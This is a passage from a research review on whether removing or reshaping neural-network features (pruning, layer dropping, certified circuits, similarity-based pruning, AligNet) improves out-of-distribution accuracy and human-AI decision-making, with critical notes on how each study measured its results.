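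Narayanaswamy, Thopalli and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization*, tested Matryoshka autoencoders on the same eight shifted tasks and found that ordinary probes still generalised better. They then trained new autoencoders on text in which they had replaced a random 30% of the tokens with "...". This breaks up words that usually occur together, so a latent cannot rely on the combination. Average AUC on the shifted tasks rose by 1.48% for one language model and 2.4% for another, but remained below that of ordinary probes.

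*Shaped SAEs* (Noroozi, Puranik and Madhow, October 2026) introduced an autoencoder that adjusts the activations before splitting them into latents. It beat the earlier autoencoders they tested when compared on SAEBench's probing tasks, but its gains on the 113 datasets were marginal. Noroozi and colleagues write that improved autoencoders have answered the earlier objections about probing, including those about shifted data, but their own experiments used the 113 datasets without the eight shifts.

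## Removing or reshaping features with no person choosing

When a network improves after a person deletes some of its features, it may have improved because removing any part of it helps, or because of the retraining that often follows, rather than because the person chose well. Human judgement adds something only if removing the features a person chooses works better than removing features without a person choosing.

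In most of the experiments below, a program chooses which parts of a network to remove based on accuracy, stability or the size of the weights, not on whether anyone can interpret them. In the two exceptions, Khani and Liang remove a readable feature they already know to be spurious, and Leavitt and Morcos train networks to have more or fewer units that respond mainly to one class, without removing anything.

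### Dropping layers from a language model

In a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, each layer adds its result to a running total:

new total = old total + α · (the layer's result)

Normally α is 1, and setting it to 0 removes the layer and every feature it computes, whether or not humans can interpret it. *TELL-TALE* (Naim, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) introduced TALE, a program that drops layers this way to suit a particular task. It chooses which layers to drop based on the model's accuracy on held-out examples of that task, without retraining the model afterwards.

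In *TAPIOCA*, Sharma, Naim and colleagues (2026) studied when dropping layers helps. They first used small transformers trained on polynomial regression, where they knew exactly which inputs were in-distribution. For instance, they trained one model on inputs between 0 and 1 and then tested it on inputs between −1 and 0. Dropping layers consistently improved accuracy on out-of-distribution inputs but did not improve it on in-distribution ones.

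They found the same pattern in a Llama language model with 8 billion weights that they had fine-tuned for mathematics. They treated a set of maths problems as in-distribution and MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, as out-of-distribution. Dropping five layers raised accuracy on MMLU by 7.4 points but lowered it on the maths problems.

Their explanation is that training adjusts each layer to the activations that familiar inputs produce. Unfamiliar inputs produce different activations, and some layers exaggerate the difference. Sharma and colleagues measured how much one early layer enlarged the activations passing through it. The typical factor was 1.22 for MMLU's mathematics questions and 8.49 for its religion questions, although the weights were the same. (That layer was not one of the five that TALE dropped.)

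They also tested whether this distortion causes the errors. They fitted a matrix that imitated layer 24 and inserted its inverse after the layer, which roughly undoes what the layer did. Accuracy on high-school mathematics questions rose from 36.0% to 37.5%, compared with 37.8% when they removed the layer. Inserting random matrices reduced accuracy almost to chance. Across all five layers, the gains from this method added up to 3.1 points, less than half of the 7.4 points from removing the layers. The distortion therefore seems to explain part of the improvement from removing layers.

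TALE chose the five layers by accuracy on MMLU, which was also the out-of-distribution data, so the result is an oracle comparison. It shows that a network can contain parts that hurt its performance under new conditions, and that a program can find them if it has labelled examples from those conditions.

### Circuits that stay the same when the examples change

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, selected features without using shifted data. They started from existing methods for finding the circuit a network uses to recognise a class. Such a method might score an image network's channels (units that each detect one pattern anywhere in the picture) by their relevance to photographs of crocodiles, then keep the top-scoring share. But a slightly different set of crocodile photographs can give a different circuit.

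Anani and colleagues therefore deleted each photograph with a probability of 60%, ran the method on what was left, and repeated this 1,000 times. They kept a channel only if they could be confident that the method would select it more than 95% of the time. This comes with a guarantee: the decision about a kept channel stays the same after up to r changes to the set of photographs, where

r = log(1.5 − τ) / log p, rounded down

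Here τ is the required share of selections and p is the probability of deletion. With τ = 0.95 and p = 0.6, the ratio is 1.17, so r is 1, which means that adding, removing or swapping any one photograph would make no difference.

The accuracy figures for circuits from 100 ImageNet classes look remarkable:

| Test images | Whole network | Ordinary circuits | Certified circuits |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 78% | 83% | 95% |
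| ImageNet-C (corrupted photographs) | 57% | 72% | 92% |
| OOD-CV (several kinds of shift) | 20% | 73% | 93% |
| ImageNet-A (photographs that networks tend to get wrong) | 7% | 60% | 94% |

These figures are much less impressive once one knows what they count. The measure is

average over classes c of (accuracy of the circuit for c on images of c)

Nobody tested the crocodile circuit on pictures of anything else, so its accuracy score doesn't reflect false alarms. A circuit that answered "crocodile" to every picture would score 100%. Some bias towards answering "crocodile" is likely, because each circuit keeps the channels that matter for its own class and drops many that would support other answers. Accuracy fell again as the circuits grew larger, which Anani and colleagues attribute to "competing or spurious features". But a classifier needs competing features to recognise that a picture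 does not show a crocodile. Anyone using these circuits on a new photograph would also have to know its class already to pick the right circuit.

The researchers also report each method's accuracy at the circuit size that worked best on each test set, which a user could not know in advance.

The objection about false alarms applies less to their language experiments. In one task, GPT-2 Small, an early language model, has to name the person in a sentence who received something, and the right name changes from prompt to prompt. On a hard version with shifted prompts, the whole model scored 79%, the ordinary circuit 85% and the certified circuit 91%. On the other two language tasks, the whole model was already at least 98% accurate on shifted prompts, so there was little room for improvement.

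For the class "digital watch", the certified circuit kept channels that responded to watch faces and dials. Many of the channels dropped from the ordinary circuit responded to hands and wrists. People can interpret these features and would call them irrelevant, but the program dropped them because their selection depended too much on which photographs it was given. A person who removes the wrist features may therefore achieve no more than a stability test would.

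### Smaller networks on unfamiliar images

Most pruning is meant to reduce the computing resources a network needs to run. A typical method removes the weights closest to zero, retrains the network, and repeats until the network is small enough. In *Lost in Pruning*, Liebenwein, Baykal and colleagues (2021) asked whether networks pruned this way are as reliable as the originals on unfamiliar images. They defined a network's *prune potential* as the largest share of its weights they could remove without raising its error by more than half a percentage point.

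| Network | Training data | Prune potential, ordinary test images | Prune potential, corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 | CIFAR-10 | 84.9% | 66.7% |
| VGG16 | CIFAR-10 | 98.0% | 80.9% |
| WRN16-8 | CIFAR-10 | 98.0% | 95.7% |
| ResNet18 | ImageNet | 85.8% | 63.6% |

VGG16 could lose 98% of its weights without a noticeable increase in error on ordinary images, but only about 81% on corrupted images. For some kinds of noise, almost any pruning of ResNet20 noticeably increased the error. Liebenwein and colleagues advise against pruning if the input data may shift unexpectedly.

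*When Does Pruning Benefit Vision Representations?* (Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues, 2025) found a similar trend in four networks on 17 sets of distorted images. Accuracy mostly fell as more weights were removed, although one small network improved at some stages on silhouettes and images with altered colours. Pruning did not reliably make the networks easier to explain either. In two convolutional networks, the share of a heat map that lay on the right object stayed level or rose as accuracy declined, but in a transformer it mostly fell with accuracy. *A Winning Hand* (2021), however, reports that compression can improve robustness to out-of-distribution data.

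The harm in *Lost in Pruning* is compatible with the gains in *TAPIOCA*, because the programs used different evidence to choose what to remove. Liebenwein and colleagues' methods ranked weights by size, or by size and activity on familiar data. These methods would remove a weight that contributed almost nothing on clean photographs, even if it helped on noisy ones. TALE measured accuracy on the shifted data, so it could keep any layer that helped there. Liebenwein and colleagues also recovered much of the lost prune potential by adding nine kinds of corruption to the training images, though the potential stayed low for some of the corruptions left out of training. Using information about the shift when pruning or training seems to matter more than how much is removed.

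In *How Does Parameter Pruning Reshape DNN Representations?*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) suggest another reason why pruning can help or harm. They break a network's score for an image into about 50 to 150 *interactions*, each the effect of a particular group of image patches. Light pruning of two CIFAR-10 networks mostly removed interactions involving four or more patches, and accuracy hardly changed. Heavier pruning also removed those involving one to three, and accuracy dropped.

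The complex interactions generalised less well, and their effects largely cancelled out. Li and colleagues measure cancellation as

1 − |sum of the effects| / (sum of their sizes)

If four removed interactions change the score by +2, −1.8, +0.9 and −1, removing them all changes it by only 0.1. The sizes of the four effects sum to 5.7, so the result is 1 − 0.1/5.7, or about 0.98. On this account, light pruning removes something like noise and heavy pruning destroys useful patterns. This does not explain why even light pruning harmed performance on noisy images in *Lost in Pruning*.

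### What retraining does, and what a network never learned

Some of the benefit of pruning comes from the retraining that goes with it. In *Pruning's Effect on Generalization Through the Lens of Training and Regularization*, Jin, Carbin and colleagues (2022) gave an image network the same cycles of retraining used in pruning but kept all its weights. On new in-distribution images, it did as well as every pruned version that kept more than 1% of its weights. An improvement after deletion and retraining is therefore weak evidence that the deletion helped, unless a control network gets the same retraining without the deletion. Random deletion can look useful for this reason, as it did in Xiong and colleagues' experiment with edited bottlenecks.

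Removing weights did help when Jin and colleagues gave some training images random labels. With 15%, 30% and 60% of the labels randomised, pruning improved one network's accuracy by 5.2%, 16.1% and 34.6%. The pruned network fitted the wrong labels less closely while still learning from the correct ones. Making the network narrower from the start had a similar effect. This is close to what the strong hypothesis predicts, since a network does better when it loses what it had memorised by accident. But a program achieved this by looking only at the size of each weight.

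Removing features cannot help if the network never learned the right ones. *Bias In, Bias Out?* (2026) describes a search for an unbiased part inside ordinary networks. In its hardest test, a spurious feature matched the correct handwritten digit in 99.9% of the training images. On test images without this link, the whole network scored 10%, the same as guessing, and the best part the search found scored 15.7%. A rival method that used unbiased training images also failed to find a good part, so there may have been none. Further training of the selected part improved it considerably. By contrast, Kirichenko and colleagues showed that the network trained on Waterbirds had already learned to recognise the birds.

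A program can also prune a network during training. *Exploring Optimal Substructure for Out-of-distribution Generalization via Feature-targeted Model Pruning* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2022) reports that SFP, the pruning method mentioned in the opening section, was up to 4.72% more accurate on shifted data than other methods that alter a network's structure, and up to 23.35% more accurate than methods that do not.

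### Why removing a spurious feature can lower accuracy

Removing a feature can do harm even when everyone agrees that it is spurious. In the mathematical model of adversarial training described earlier, accuracy fell because the lost features carried information that the remaining feature lacked. *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately* (Khani and Liang, 2020) shows that accuracy can fall even if the spurious feature adds no information.

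Suppose the right answer y depends on two core features, z₁ and z₂, and a spurious feature s is a different mixture of the same two:

y = 2z₁ + 2z₂

s = z₁ + kz₂

The only training example has z₁ = 1 and z₂ = 0, so s = 1 and y = 2. The model learns a weight a for z₁, a weight b for z₂ and, if it may use s, a weight w for s. Many sets of weights fit this example. Khani and Liang assume that training settles on the set with the smallest sum of squares, which matches what other researchers have found about the usual training procedure.

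Without s, the weight a must be 2. The example does not constrain b, so the smallest choice is b = 0, and the model predicts 2z₁.

With s, the weights must satisfy a + w = 2. The sum a² + w² is smallest when a = w = 1, which gives 2 instead of 4. The model then predicts

z₁ + s = z₁ + (z₁ + kz₂) = 2z₁ + kz₂

So the model with s acts as if it had given z₂ a weight of k, although it has never seen z₂ vary. The correct weight is 2. Removing s changes the weight from k to 0, which makes the error larger whenever k is between 0 and 4. For a new case with z₁ = z₂ = 1, where the right answer is 4, the predictions are:

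| Value of k | Prediction with s | Prediction without s |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 1 | 3 | 2 |
| −1 | 1 | 2 |

The spurious feature serves as a guess about whatever the training data left out, and the guess can be good or bad. With more features and examples, its weight is

w = θᵀΠβ / (1 + βᵀΠβ)

where θ lists the true weights of the core features in y, β lists their weights in s, and Π keeps only the directions that occur in the training data. In the example, this gives (2 × 1) / (1 + 1 × 1) = 1, as before.

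The same removal can help some groups and harm others. Suppose there is a third core feature, so that y = 2z₁ + 2z₂ + 2z₃, and let s = z₁ + 2z₂ − 2z₃. After training on one example where only z₁ is present, the model with s predicts 2z₁ + 2z₂ − 2z₃ and the model without it predicts 2z₁. For a new case with z₁ = z₂ = 1 and z₃ = 0, removing s changes the prediction from 4, which is correct, to 2. For a new case with z₁ = z₃ = 1 and z₂ = 0, removing s changes the prediction from 0 to 2, which is closer to the correct value of 4.

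Khani and Liang prove that the relationship between a feature s and the target y in the data is not enough to tell whether removing s will raise or lower the error. Either can happen even if the training set is balanced so that s does not predict y. The effect depends on whether s and y depend in similar ways on features that did not vary in training, and on how much those features vary in the group being tested.

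Removing one spurious feature can also make a model rely more on another. Suppose y is the same as before, but there are two spurious features, s₁ = z₁ − 3z₂ and s₂ = z₁ − 3z₃. With both available, the model gives each a weight of 2/3. Removing s₂ raises the weight of s₁ to 1 and moves the model's effective weight for z₂ from −2 to −3, further from the correct value of 2. Everybody would reject the feature removed here, unlike the uninterpretable feature in the opening worked example.

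Khani and Liang checked these effects in small networks trained on only 1,000 labelled images. In one task, each image showed two handwritten digits side by side. The label was the left digit, and the right digit matched it 90% of the time. In the other task, the network had to judge whether a celebrity was wearing lipstick, and the spurious feature was whether the celebrity wore earrings.

| Group | Share of data | Accuracy with the spurious feature | Accuracy without it |
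|---|---|---|---|
| Digits: all | 100% | 92.7% | 92.1% |
| Digits: matching pair | 90% | 96.6% | 94.8% |
| Digits: different pair | 10% | 53.4% | 64.1% |
| Lipstick: all | 100% | 83.5% | 82.5% |
| Neither lipstick nor earrings | 52.0% | 85.4% | 82.0% |
| Earrings only | 3.4% | 33.3% | 59.1% |
| Lipstick only | 28.8% | 79.6% | 85.2% |
| Both | 15.8% | 95.0% | 84.1% |

Average accuracy fell slightly in both tasks, while worst-group accuracy rose by 11 and 26 points. By the calculation used in earlier sections, the digit network without the spurious feature is more accurate overall when more than about 14% of the pairs differ. These results don't show what would happen if the network could not detect earrings at all, because the researchers only withheld the spurious feature as a separate input, and the earrings were still visible in the photographs.

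Hiding features can greatly reduce accuracy on a particular group of examples. In a third task, the researchers hid identity words, such as "gay" and "black", from a network that had to detect toxic comments. Among comments that had contained the word "gay", accuracy rose by 19 points on harmless ones but fell by 40 points on toxic ones. Some of this loss was unavoidable, because whether a comment is toxic can depend on whom it is about.

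More training data reduced the gap between the digit networks, as the theory predicts, because more data leaves fewer directions unseen. Unlabelled data can also help. Khani and Liang used the network with the spurious feature to label 50,000 more images, then added these labels to the training data for a network without that feature. The second network recovered the lost accuracy on digits (92.7%) and most of it on lipstick (83.2%), but accuracy for people wearing only earrings stayed at 58.7%. A person who deletes a feature could often do better by also retraining the network this way.

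### Training units to respond to one class

Networks can also become more or less readable during training, with nothing removed afterwards. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, tested one version of this idea. They measured how far each unit in an image network responds to a single class:

selectivity = (m − r) / (m + r)

Here m is the unit's average activation on the class that activates it most, and r is its average activation on all the other classes. A unit that averages 6 on cats and 2 on everything else scores 0.5. A unit that responds only to cats scores 1, and one that responds equally to every class scores 0.

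They then trained networks to minimise

classification error − α · (average selectivity)

With a positive α, training favours selective units. With a negative α, it discourages them.

Discouraging selectivity did little harm to accuracy and sometimes improved it. When ResNet18 was trained on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, setting α to −1 lowered average selectivity from 0.35 to 0.22 and raised accuracy from 51.57% to 53.60%. At α = −3, selectivity fell to 0.12 and accuracy was about the same as without the penalty. A smaller network trained on CIFAR-10 lost only about 2% of its accuracy when its selectivity fell to a twentieth of the original level.

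Encouraging selectivity always lowered accuracy. Even the smallest positive α tested measurably lowered ResNet18's accuracy, and α = 5 reduced it to about 25%.

*Linking average- and worst-case perturbation robustness via class selectivity and dimensionality* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) tested similar networks on altered images. Discouraging selectivity raised ResNet18's accuracy on corrupted images from 13.5% to 17% and improved it for all 15 types of corruption. But networks with less selective units were easier to fool with adversarial attacks.

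Leavitt and Morcos suggest that this is because a less selective network spreads information about each class over many units. Random noise pushes these units in different directions, so much of its effect is diluted, but an attacker can push them all the same way. They are also easier to exploit than units in selective networks because they respond to small changes more consistently from image to image, whereas each unit in a selective network responds to changes in some images but not in others.

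Training networks on adversarial attacks also made their units more selective. Adversarial training often improves accuracy on corrupted images, as it did for the medical images described earlier, but raising selectivity directly either lowered that accuracy or had no effect. The increase in selectivity is therefore unlikely to cause the improvement.

### Selective units and readable units

Meta AI (2020), where Leavitt and Morcos worked, summarised this research for general readers. It treated class-selective units as the easily interpretable ones and concluded that "easily interpretable neurons can impair DNN function" (a DNN is a deep neural network). But selectivity is a poor substitute for interpretability, so these experiments are not strong evidence against the idea that readable networks generalise better.

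A CIFAR-10 unit that detects animals might average 5 on each of the six animal classes and 0 on each of the four vehicle classes. Anyone who saw what activated it could state its meaning, but its selectivity is only 0.29, because r is 25/9, or about 2.8. A unit that responds to a faint texture found only in the cat photographs would score 1, even if nobody could see the texture. A unit that responds to a watermark found only in those photographs would also score 1, although people could read the watermark and would reject it.

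Features that many classes share may be more useful, as shared attributes seem to have been in Koh and colleagues' test with shuffled backgrounds. A penalty that pushes every unit towards one class discourages such features. The harm from high selectivity may therefore come from losing shared features, whether or not people could interpret them.

Leavitt and Morcos acknowledge that a unit with a little information about many classes gets a low selectivity score, and that their results cover only image classifiers. They did rule out the possibility that selectivity had merely shifted from single units to directions that combine several units. The selectivity of the most selective directions they found had fallen too, except in the last layers. They did not ask people to interpret any units in either study, so it is unknown whether people would have found the less selective networks harder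 to understand.

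## Keeping the features that match human judgements of similarity

Unlike class selectivity, similarity ratings require human judgements, but nobody has to describe what a feature means. Researchers ask people how alike two images are, then keep or strengthen the features that make a network's own comparisons agree with the answers. The pruning studies below remove features that do not help to reproduce the ratings, whether or not anyone could interpret those features, so the studies do not test the strong hypothesis directly.

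*Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) reports a strong correlation between how interpretable a vision network is and how well it matches people's broad judgements of similarity. It found no significant correlation between interpretability and relying on the same parts of an image as people do. The p-values for that second result imply a sample of only about six networks, so the study could easily have missed a real link.

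### Pruning a layer to fit people's ratings

The main pruning study comes from Uri Hasson's group at the University of Trento. In *Improved prediction of behavioral and neural similarity spaces using pruned DNNs* (2023), Tarigopula, Fairhall and colleagues worked on the 4,096 features in the last hidden layer of VGG-19, an image network from 2014. They used similarity ratings from *Evaluating (and improving) the correspondence between deep neural networks and human representations* (2017) for every pair of images within each of six sets of 120.

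The researchers compared the network's activations for each pair of images to get a similarity score. They then calculated R², the share of the variation in people's ratings that these scores account for. To rank the features, they removed each one in turn and put it back:

contribution = R² with all features − R² without this feature

If R² is 0.610 with all the features and 0.612 without one of them, that feature's contribution is −0.002, and the network matches human similarity judgements slightly better without it. After ranking all 4,096 features by contribution, the researchers started from an empty set, added features from the highest contribution to the lowest, and kept the set with the highest R².

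They chose the features using 96 of the 120 images and calculated R² on the other 24, repeating this five times with different images held out. They compared pruning with *reweighting*, an older method that keeps every feature but multiplies its effect on the similarity score by a weight:

similarity of images A and B = w₁a₁b₁ + w₂a₂b₂ + w₃a₃b₃ + …

Here a and b are the activations for the two images. Pruning in effect allows only weights of 0 and 1. The table gives R² on the held-out images.

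| Image set | All features | Reweighted, any weights | Reweighted, no negative weights | Pruned | Features kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 807 |
| Vehicles | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.55 | 647 |
| Fruits | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.39 | 563 |
| Furniture | 0.29 | 0.34 | 0.37 | 0.38 | 557 |
| Vegetables | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.31 | 0.41 | 605 |
| Mixed | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.56 | 830 |

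Pruning improved the match with human similarity judgements on all six sets while keeping 14% to 20% of the features. In a second dataset, pruning with one group's judgements also improved the match for another group, who had judged different images of the same kinds of object. R² rose from 0.25 to 0.29 in one comparison and from 0.22 to 0.25 in the other. *Explaining Human Comparisons using Alignment-Importance Heatmaps* (2024) reports that selecting whole channels in a similar way improved predictions in all 12 cases tested.

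Tarigopula and colleagues suggest that many of the features that pruning removed separate a whole category from everything else. For example, a feature that detects fruit has much the same value for an apple and a pear, so it doesn't help in judging how similar they are. Anyone could understand such a feature, so the removed features were not necessarily obscure.

Some of the improvement may also come from how researchers calculate similarity. In *The Impact of Rarely-firing Nodes in Neural Networks on Representational Geometry*, Truong, Bavaresco and Hasson give an example with two images and six features, one of which is zero for both images. The correlation between the images' activations is 0.62 with that feature and −0.06 without it, because a shared zero counts as a resemblance. When they removed rarely active features, without using human ratings, the match with human judgements improved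 slightly on two of the six image sets. The features that never responded to fruit responded to other things, such as strong vertical patterns in pictures of dogs and people.

### What the pruned network can still recognise

Tarigopula and colleagues then tested the pruned networks on 50,000 ImageNet photographs. The original network classified 74.5% of them correctly. The pruned versions, one for each image set, scored between 56% and 66%, and the reweighted versions never exceeded 9%.

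The comparison with reweighting is less impressive than it looks, because the 9% applies only when weights can be negative. A negative weight turns evidence for a class into evidence against it. When the researchers allowed only positive weights, reweighted networks were slightly less accurate than pruned ones. The researchers also did not retrain the final layer after pruning or reweighting, and retraining might have recovered some of the lost accuracy.

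Pruning also biased the network towards the category it had been fitted to. Among images that the networks got badly wrong, the original network mistook 5% of the non-animals for animals, while the network pruned to match ratings of animals mistook 30%.

Features that predict human ratings do not necessarily make a network accurate on OOD data. The accuracy figures above are all in-distribution, since VGG-19 was trained on ImageNet photographs. A feature can also match people's ratings and still be spurious. For example, people might rate a gull and a dolphin as fairly similar because both live at sea. A feature for water would help to reproduce that rating, but it also causes networks to misclassify birds in Waterbirds.

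### Showing people similar past cases

Features that match human judgements of similarity may be more useful for helping people make decisions. In *case-based decision support*, a program finds labelled past cases that resemble a new one, and a person compares them with the new one before deciding. This works badly if cases that are close together in the network's features look unrelated to the person.

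To bring the two closer, Liu, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Human-Compatible Representations for Case-Based Decision Support*, trained networks on labels and human judgements together. Crowd workers saw a reference image r and chose which of two others looked more like it. If they chose a over b, the network should place r closer to a. Training minimises

λ · Σ[−log p(y | x)] + (1 − λ) · Σ[max(d(r, a) − d(r, b) + 1, 0)]

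The first sum is the usual classification error, where p(y | x) is the probability that the network gives to the right label. In the second, d is the distance between two images in the network's features. If r is 2 units from a and 2.4 from b, the penalty is 0.6, and it falls to zero once b is at least 1 unit farther from r than a is. The researchers set λ to 0.5, while setting it to 1 gives an ordinary classifier.

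They tried this on two tasks. One was to tell butterflies from moths in 200 photographs, with 4,000 similarity judgements from 80 people. The other was to detect pneumonia in 3,166 chest X-rays, with 2,000 judgements from 100 people.

New participants then classified test images. Beside each one they saw the nearest training image from each class, in random order, but never the network's prediction. Other groups saw random examples or a "persuasive" pair: the nearest image in the predicted class and the farthest image in the other class. Each of the five groups in the butterfly task had 30 people. For the X-rays, 252 people without medical training passed the attention checks.

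| Examples shown | Human accuracy, butterflies and moths | Human accuracy, chest X-rays |
|---|---|---|
| Random, one from each class | 77.5% | 65.9% |
| Nearest, network trained on labels alone | 60.5% | 63.8% |
| Nearest, human-compatible network | 95.3% | 79.1% |
| Persuasive, network trained on labels alone | 79.5% | 77.0% |
| Persuasive, human-compatible network | 97.8% | 90.0% |

Showing people the nearest examples chosen by the human-compatible network raised their accuracy by 35 points on butterflies and 15 on X-rays. People did worse on butterflies with the ordinary network's examples than with random ones, presumably because the example from the wrong class often looked more like the test image than the example from the right class did.

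The persuasive pairs gave the best results, but Liu and colleagues do not recommend them. These pairs push people towards the network's answer, which helps only when the network is right.

The ordinary networks alone were 97.5% accurate on butterflies and 97.3% on X-rays, still better than people did with the nearest examples. The method is therefore most useful where a person has to make the final decision for legal or ethical reasons. No group worked without examples, so the experiment does not measure how much the examples improved people's accuracy.

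### Better features or better examples?

The improvement came directly from better-chosen examples. Participants saw only pictures and labels, so the network's features could affect them only through the choice of pictures. The researchers did not remove any features. The results provide little evidence about whether making a network's features more human-like would help people work with its predictions.

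A simulation by Liu and colleagues helps to explain what made the examples better. They generated pictures of two fictional insects that differ in head and body size, with tail length and texture as distractions. A simulated person classified each picture by picking the example it judged more similar, which gave the right class 92% of the time.

| What the network learned from besides labels | Simulated person's accuracy |
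|---|---|
| Nothing | 89.7% |
| Comparisons derived from the labels | 72.3% |
| All of the person's similarity judgements | 88.0% |
| The judgements that did not conflict with the labels | 94.9% |
| Only judgements between two images of the same class | 96.0% |

The last row shows that the judgements added information beyond the labels, since choosing between two images of the same class doesn't indicate which class is right. But using all of the judgements was no better than using none. People's sense of similarity can depend on things irrelevant to the task, and a network that copies it in full will choose misleading examples. For the butterfly experiment, the researchers removed the 16% of human judgements that conflicted with the labels, so the network that helped people was human-like only where human intuition agreed with the right answer.

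The size of the butterfly result is hard to explain. A second simulated person, a network trained on the real similarity judgements, scored 87.5% with either network's examples, whereas real people scored 60.5% with one network's examples and 95.3% with the other's. When people compared the two networks' examples from the predicted class, they judged the human-compatible network's example more similar only 53% of the time. The experiment used one network of each kind and 40 test images, so a different pair of networks might give a smaller gap.

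A teaching experiment separately supports the value of machines and people judging similarity alike. In *Representational Alignment Supports Effective Machine Teaching* (2024), 480 people learned to label items from a machine teacher, and they were generally more accurate when the teacher's similarity judgements were closer to their own. An error-free teacher with an alignment score of 0.3 was about as effective as one with a score of 0.8 that was wrong 40% of the time. However, the researchers varied the error rate by calculation after the experiment, and the pattern was less clear when the classes formed columns, which people did not seem to expect.

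### Reshaping features and testing them on new data

More recent work has measured OOD accuracy after reshaping features instead of removing them. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, used an existing collection of judgements in which people saw three objects and picked the odd one out. They adjusted the features of a strong image network, SigLIP, which raised how often its choices matched people's from 44.2% to 61.7%. Because people disagree with each other, the best possible score is about 66.7%.

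The adjusted network then served as a teacher. It judged 10 million sets of three ImageNet photographs, and other networks learned to reproduce its probabilities. With similarity scores s for the three possible pairs, the probability that images 1 and 2 are the closest pair is

exp(s₁₂) / (exp(s₁₂) + exp(s₁₃) + exp(s₂₃))

For instance, scores of 2, 1 and 0 give probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%. A network that learns these probabilities also learns how clear-cut each choice is.

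This training, called AligNet, moved images from the same broad category closer together. In one ordinary network, lizards had been close to some plants and fruits with similar textures, colours or backgrounds. After AligNet training, they were close to other animals.

To test the new features, the researchers froze them and trained a simple classifier on top. On BREEDS, where a classifier might learn "dog" from Dalmatians and then face poodles, accuracy rose for every network. The average changes on versions of ImageNet were smaller:

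| Test images | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs with corrected labels | +1.5 points |
| Photographs that networks tend to get wrong | +5.6 points |
| Corrupted photographs | +1.8 points |
| Drawings, sculptures and other renditions | +1.4 points |

AligNet raised both in-distribution and OOD accuracy on average, whereas most of the removals described so far raised OOD accuracy but lowered in-distribution accuracy. But the SigLIP networks became slightly worse on corrupted photographs and renditions. For SigLIP2, a newer and stronger network, the effect on the ImageNet variants was negligible or harmful. The benefit may therefore shrink as networks improve.

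It is also unclear how much of the benefit came from the human judgements. As a control, Muttenthaler and colleagues trained networks with a teacher that had not learned from these judgements. In tests of learning a class from a single example, this control produced most of the improvement, and the human judgements added a small but consistent amount. The evidence that human judgements helped on BREEDS is indirect. SigLIP itself improved after training on its own human-adjusted judgements. Training networks directly on the human judgements, without a teacher, nearly always made them worse than the originals at learning ImageNet classes from one example.

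Muttenthaler and colleagues found that when an AligNet network and a control network disagreed about similarity, every participant agreed with the AligNet network more often than with the control. This could make an AligNet network easier to anticipate, but its advice could be less valuable if it comes to share people's mistakes, as the shape-only network did in the opening worked example. The study did not measure how well people and these networks perform together.

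How much a network's mistakes overlap with people's depends on how unfamiliar the images are, as well as on the type of network. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (2026) compared people's errors on distorted images with those of several kinds of network. Vision transformers made errors more like people's than convolutional networks did on mildly unfamiliar images, but convolutional networks were closer to people on very unfamiliar ones. Someone who learns when to overrule a network by using it on familiar images may therefore misjudge it when the images become much less familiar.

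## People deciding with advice from simpler models

Removing the features that nobody understands from a network might help people predict its behaviour and so judge better when to overrule it. The experiments below test parts of that argument. Only one removed anything from a network, and a program chose what to remove by the size of the weights. The others kept the model's features and changed how much of its workings people saw, which parts of an image it used, or how familiar its cases were.

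### When advice adds something

*Complementary performance* is a strict test of advice. A person and a model achieve it when they do better together than either does alone:

team's accuracy > the higher of the person's accuracy and the model's accuracy

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful*, describe an experiment in which people advised by a model outperformed both people alone and the model alone on one task but not on another. People alone classified 81% of bird images correctly and the model alone 73%, while people who saw the model's predictions reached 90%. In detecting fake hotel reviews, the model's advice raised people's accuracy from 55% to 69%, but the model alone scored 73%.

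A person working with a model can do better than either alone only if the two make different mistakes and the person can often tell which of them is right. Restricting the model to features that people understand could make its mistakes easier to spot, but it could also make the model repeat people's mistakes, as the shape-only network did in the opening worked example.

### The same predictions, presented in four ways

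Changing what people see can matter a great deal, as it did when a network with human-compatible representations chose the example pictures. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues tested whether showing people a smaller model or its workings also helps. They ran four experiments with 3,800 online participants in total and registered their hypotheses before each one.

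Participants estimated the selling prices of apartments on New York's Upper West Side with help from a model. They always saw eight facts about each apartment, such as its floor area, its number of bathrooms and its distance from the subway. One version of the model used only bathrooms and floor area, and added $350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot to a constant. The other used all eight facts. Some participants saw the model's weights and others saw only its prediction, which made four groups. A fifth group had no model.

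The two versions gave the same prediction, rounded to the nearest $100,000, for all but one apartment. Differences between the four groups therefore came from the presentation. The experiments don't show how removing features affects a model's accuracy. They also didn't test removing features that people cannot interpret, since all eight facts were easy to understand.

In the first experiment, 1,250 people practised on ten apartments and learned the real price of each. For each of twelve new apartments, they then guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and gave their own estimate. If m is the model's prediction, g the person's guess at it, u the person's own estimate and a the actual price, the three measures are

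|m − g|, the error in predicting the model

|m − u|, the distance between the person's estimate and the advice

|a − u|, the error in the person's estimate

Suppose the model predicts $1.2 million for an apartment that sold for $1.3 million. Someone guesses that the model will predict $1 million, then estimates the price at $1.1 million. Their three scores are $200,000 for the error in guessing the model's prediction, $100,000 for the gap between their estimate and that prediction, and $200,000 for the gap between their estimate and the sale price.

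The 2021 version of the paper gives these averages for the ten ordinary apartments, in an experiment where the average selling price was $1.2 million:

| What people saw | Error in predicting the model | Distance from the advice | Error in own estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two inputs, weights shown | $132,000 | $155,000 | $233,000 |
| Eight inputs, weights shown | $261,000 | $164,000 | $248,000 |
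| Two inputs, weights hidden | $206,000 | $144,000 | $232,000 |
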